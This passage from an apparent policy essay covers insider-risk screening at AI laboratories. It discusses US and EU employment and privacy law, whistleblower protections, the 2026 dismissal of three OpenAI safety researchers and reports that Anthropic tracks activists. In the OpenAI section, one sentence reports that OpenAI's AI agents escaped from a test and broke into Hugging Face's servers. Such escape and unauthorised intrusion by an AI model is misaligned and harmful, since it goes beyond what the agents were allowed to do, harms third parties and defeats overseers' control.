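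These frameworks were written mainly to prevent theft by well-resourced attackers, which helps to explain the pattern. Google DeepMind asks for the strictest protection where a rival state would gain most from stealing a model, whereas an extremist might care much more about getting help to make a virus.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making models more capable. None of these steps specifically targets insiders, but the 14-day wait could help if the security team uses it to set up access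 controls before hundreds of researchers start working with the model.

### American limits on vetting

In the United States, an employer that buys a background report from a screening company must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, even if the report contains nothing about credit. Before ordering the report, the employer must tell the applicant about it in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, and allow a reasonable time to dispute mistakes. This delays hiring a little, but it protects applicants whom the screening company has confused with someone else.

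The rules are looser when an employer hires an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct. The employer doesn't have to give the employee advance warning, which might lead a guilty person to destroy evidence. If it dismisses the employee because of what the investigator finds, it must give the employee a summary of the findings.

Federal law also forbids discrimination based on religion or national origin. A laboratory cannot put Muslim applicants or Chinese-born engineers through extra checks because of their faith or birthplace. A rule that applies to everyone can also be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group and the job does not require the rule. An exception covers jobs that legally require a security clearance, but most laboratory jobs do not require one.

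An employer can still respond to conduct, which Nidal Hasan's superiors in the Army failed to do. A company that acts on an employee's defence of mass murder has a strong legal position if it would respond the same way to a Christian or an atheist who said the same thing.

Other federal laws would prevent a private laboratory from copying the Energy Department's reliability programme unchanged. Most private employers may not use a polygraph to screen applicants. Disability law bars medical examinations, including many psychological tests, until the employer has made a job offer. After that, the employer may examine new recruits if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. It may examine existing staff only for a work-related reason.

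California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, adds further limits. Most employers there may ask about convictions only after making a conditional offer, and they must consider how each conviction relates to the job. They generally cannot ask about an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. They also cannot demand access to an applicant's personal social-media account, although they may read public posts.

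California's Labor Code also forbids employers from making rules that keep employees out of politics, or from using the threat of dismissal to control their political activity. Another provision extends this protection to applicants. Courts have read "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause outside party politics. No equivalent federal law covers private employers, since the First Amendment restrains only the government, and many states offer little protection. A laboratory with offices in several states would find it simplest to apply California's rule everywhere.

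### European data protection

American law mostly regulates certain kinds of report and forbids certain reasons for a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires an employer to have a lawful basis for collecting or keeping any personal information, and to collect no more than it needs. Consent is seldom a good basis at work, because an applicant who wants the job cannot easily refuse. Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, and these apply to Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

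The GDPR prohibits employers from processing information about a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership or health unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, such as a signed article. But the employer still needs a lawful basis for using the article and a reason it matters for the job. A company can use information about criminal convictions only where EU or national law allows.

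The EU's Code of Practice calls for background checks on people near unreleased weights, but the GDPR limits what those checks may contain. A laboratory can comply with both by checking identity, qualifications and, where national law permits, criminal convictions for a defined group of jobs. Searching every employee's political history would be very hard to justify.

Monitoring existing staff raises similar questions. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer dismissed over private messages on a work account. Those courts had not properly examined whether his employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or could have used a less intrusive method. A laboratory that tells staff it logs every request to an unfiltered model, and explains why, has a much better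 case than one that reads their messages without telling them.

European employees can usually ask to see the information an employer holds about them, though exceptions may protect an investigation or another person's privacy. An insider-risk team that keeps records of unresolved concerns for several years has to be ready to justify what the records contain and how long it has kept them. California's consumer privacy law now gives workers and applicants some similar protections, including the right to ask many large employers what information they have collected.

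### An applicant who belongs to a protest group

Suppose an engineer applies to train models at a laboratory in San Francisco. A screening company reports that she belongs to a group that holds lawful protests outside AI companies and wants the government to ban frontier models. She was also arrested at a demonstration years ago but never convicted.

The laboratory should not reject her for her membership, which is political activity protected by California law. It should also ignore the arrest. If it wanted to reject her for something else in the report, such as a degree she claimed but did not earn, it would first have to show her the report and give her time to correct it.

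The laboratory may ask her, as it asks every applicant for the job, whether she will follow the confidentiality and security rules, whether she is willing to do the work described, and whether she has obligations to another organisation that would conflict with it. If she replied that she would leak the weights or damage a training run, the laboratory could reject her for that answer, regardless of her views on regulation.

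A background team could also pass on only facts that bear on the job, so that the hiring manager doesn't learn of a candidate's membership in a political group. This protects the candidate from prejudice and the company from an accusation that it used the information.

Suppose the report also contains a public post saying she intended to shoot one of the company's executives. A threat of violence is not protected political activity. The laboratory could immediately stop the application, warn the executive, preserve the post and call the police. California also lets an employer ask a court for a restraining order against someone who has made a credible threat of violence towards an employee. The laboratory should still check that she wrote the post, since the author could be someone with the same name or someone who stole her account. If it rejects her because of the screening company's report,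 the notice rules still apply, but they don't require it to wait before calling the police.

If another member of the group made the threat instead, her membership does not make her responsible for it. The laboratory could look at whether she helped or encouraged that person, but would have no grounds to act against her if she had only attended the same lawful protests.

At a London or Paris office, the laboratory would first have to justify searching for political memberships, and it may be that it should not have searched for them at all. British equality law can also protect a serious philosophical belief. In a 2009 case, an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify, provided that it was compatible with human dignity and the rights of others. A sincere belief that AI endangers humanity might meet that test, but a belief in killing AI researchers would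 not. In Europe too, a laboratory that found a threatening post would have good reason to keep it and pass it to the police.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who secretly copies documents to show a regulator may look much the same in security logs as one who copies them for a rival. The law treats the two differently, but only within limits.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A company cannot block such a report with a confidentiality agreement or punish the employee for making it. Large developers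 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

These protections do not cover most other engineers, though an older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. Neither law gives general protection to someone who takes a safety concern to a journalist or an outside research group. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can also protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

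The Code of Practice gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, not a list of compulsory measures. The signs include internal channels that people use, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report serious risks to the authorities.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how hard it can be to distinguish a breach of confidentiality from a safety researcher's work. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 1 October 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

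The three dismissed researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and that the company responded publicly on 9 October. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe the violations in more detail.

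Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

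The public facts don't show who is right, because that depends on what the three shared and what they had permission to share, and Chan reports little about either. A company can legitimately restrict what its staff send to an outside evaluator, even one it has invited in. But managers could easily use an unclear rule, or one they enforce only against critics, to remove those critics.

SB 53 might offer them only limited help. Their jobs may well have put them among the employees it protects, but METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so a disclosure to METR would fall outside the statute's list of recipients. The law could protect them if the company dismissed them for raising concerns with their own managers and those concerns met its other conditions.

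Nobody has accused the three of violence, sabotage or sympathy with either. Their case is relevant here because an insider-risk programme would probably handle it with the same staff and logs it uses to look for extremists. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If so, security could suffer considerably, because employees who are afraid to criticise a safety decision may also hesitate to report a colleague. A laboratory could reduce this danger by letting someone outside both the security team and research management review any dismissal of a safety researcher over information sharing. Before an outside evaluation begins, it could also write down what staff may send and who can approve exceptions.

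### Reports that Anthropic monitors activists

In September 2026 The American Prospect published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw into Anthropic's security team. Boguslaw described an extensive system for tracking activists who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence came mainly from a job advertisement and a podcast.

The advertisement, from August, was for an analyst to identify, track and investigate global threats. It listed activism alongside terrorism, crime and targeting by foreign states. In the podcast, recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had warned the team that a protest would start earlier than planned. The team had about 60 minutes to change a visiting executive's route and use a hotel's service entrance. Another manager spoke of moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" handling of threats.

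The evidence supports a narrower claim than Boguslaw's description of this as a "pre-crime" approach. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that the evidence does not show that Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime, or that it investigated anyone at the protest. There is also no evidence that the company used Claude for this purpose, which matters because its usage policy forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing. Steering an executive around a crowd is ordinary protective work, but listing activism as a threat beside terrorism is harder to defend because it encourages analysts to treat the two as differing only in degree.

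Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. Three days later, a short Turkish news item, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), reported that the company rejects the claims. Anthropic had given its fullest explanation in July, before the investigation, when it told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the Journal, several people involved in incidents reported to the police were already on the company's list. That is some evidence that the process finds the right people, but judging it also requires knowing how many others on the list have done nothing.

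In one case, Anthropic reported a man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and the police neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic cited its own policy in refusing to show officers the messages, which made it harder for them to judge whether he was serious. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, who had some sympathy for the company because it could face significant liability if it stays silent and someone dies. Goldman also expects AI companies to report more people who should not be targets as public hostility to the companies grows.

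In the United States, a private company may generally read public posts and note where a protest will take place. The legal risk rises when that information can influence decisions about employees or applicants. If Anthropic's recruiters could search a list of activists, a rejected applicant in California might reasonably argue that they were turned down because of their politics. A list limited to people who have made threats, stalked staff or tried to enter a building would be legally safer and more useful to recruiters. It might also have linked the man accused of threatening employees' children to the application he made under a false name.

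Labour disputes need the same separation. Boguslaw reports that the security guards who patrol Anthropic's and OpenAI's premises authorised a strike over pay in early September, and that Anthropic advised its employees to work from home. Because the guards are insiders with access to the buildings, a security team might be tempted to watch the organisers. Federal labour law forbids an employer to spy on its workers' union activity or give them the impression that it is doing so. The company can plan for having fewer guards, and can investigate a guard who threatens someone, without recording who attends union meetings.
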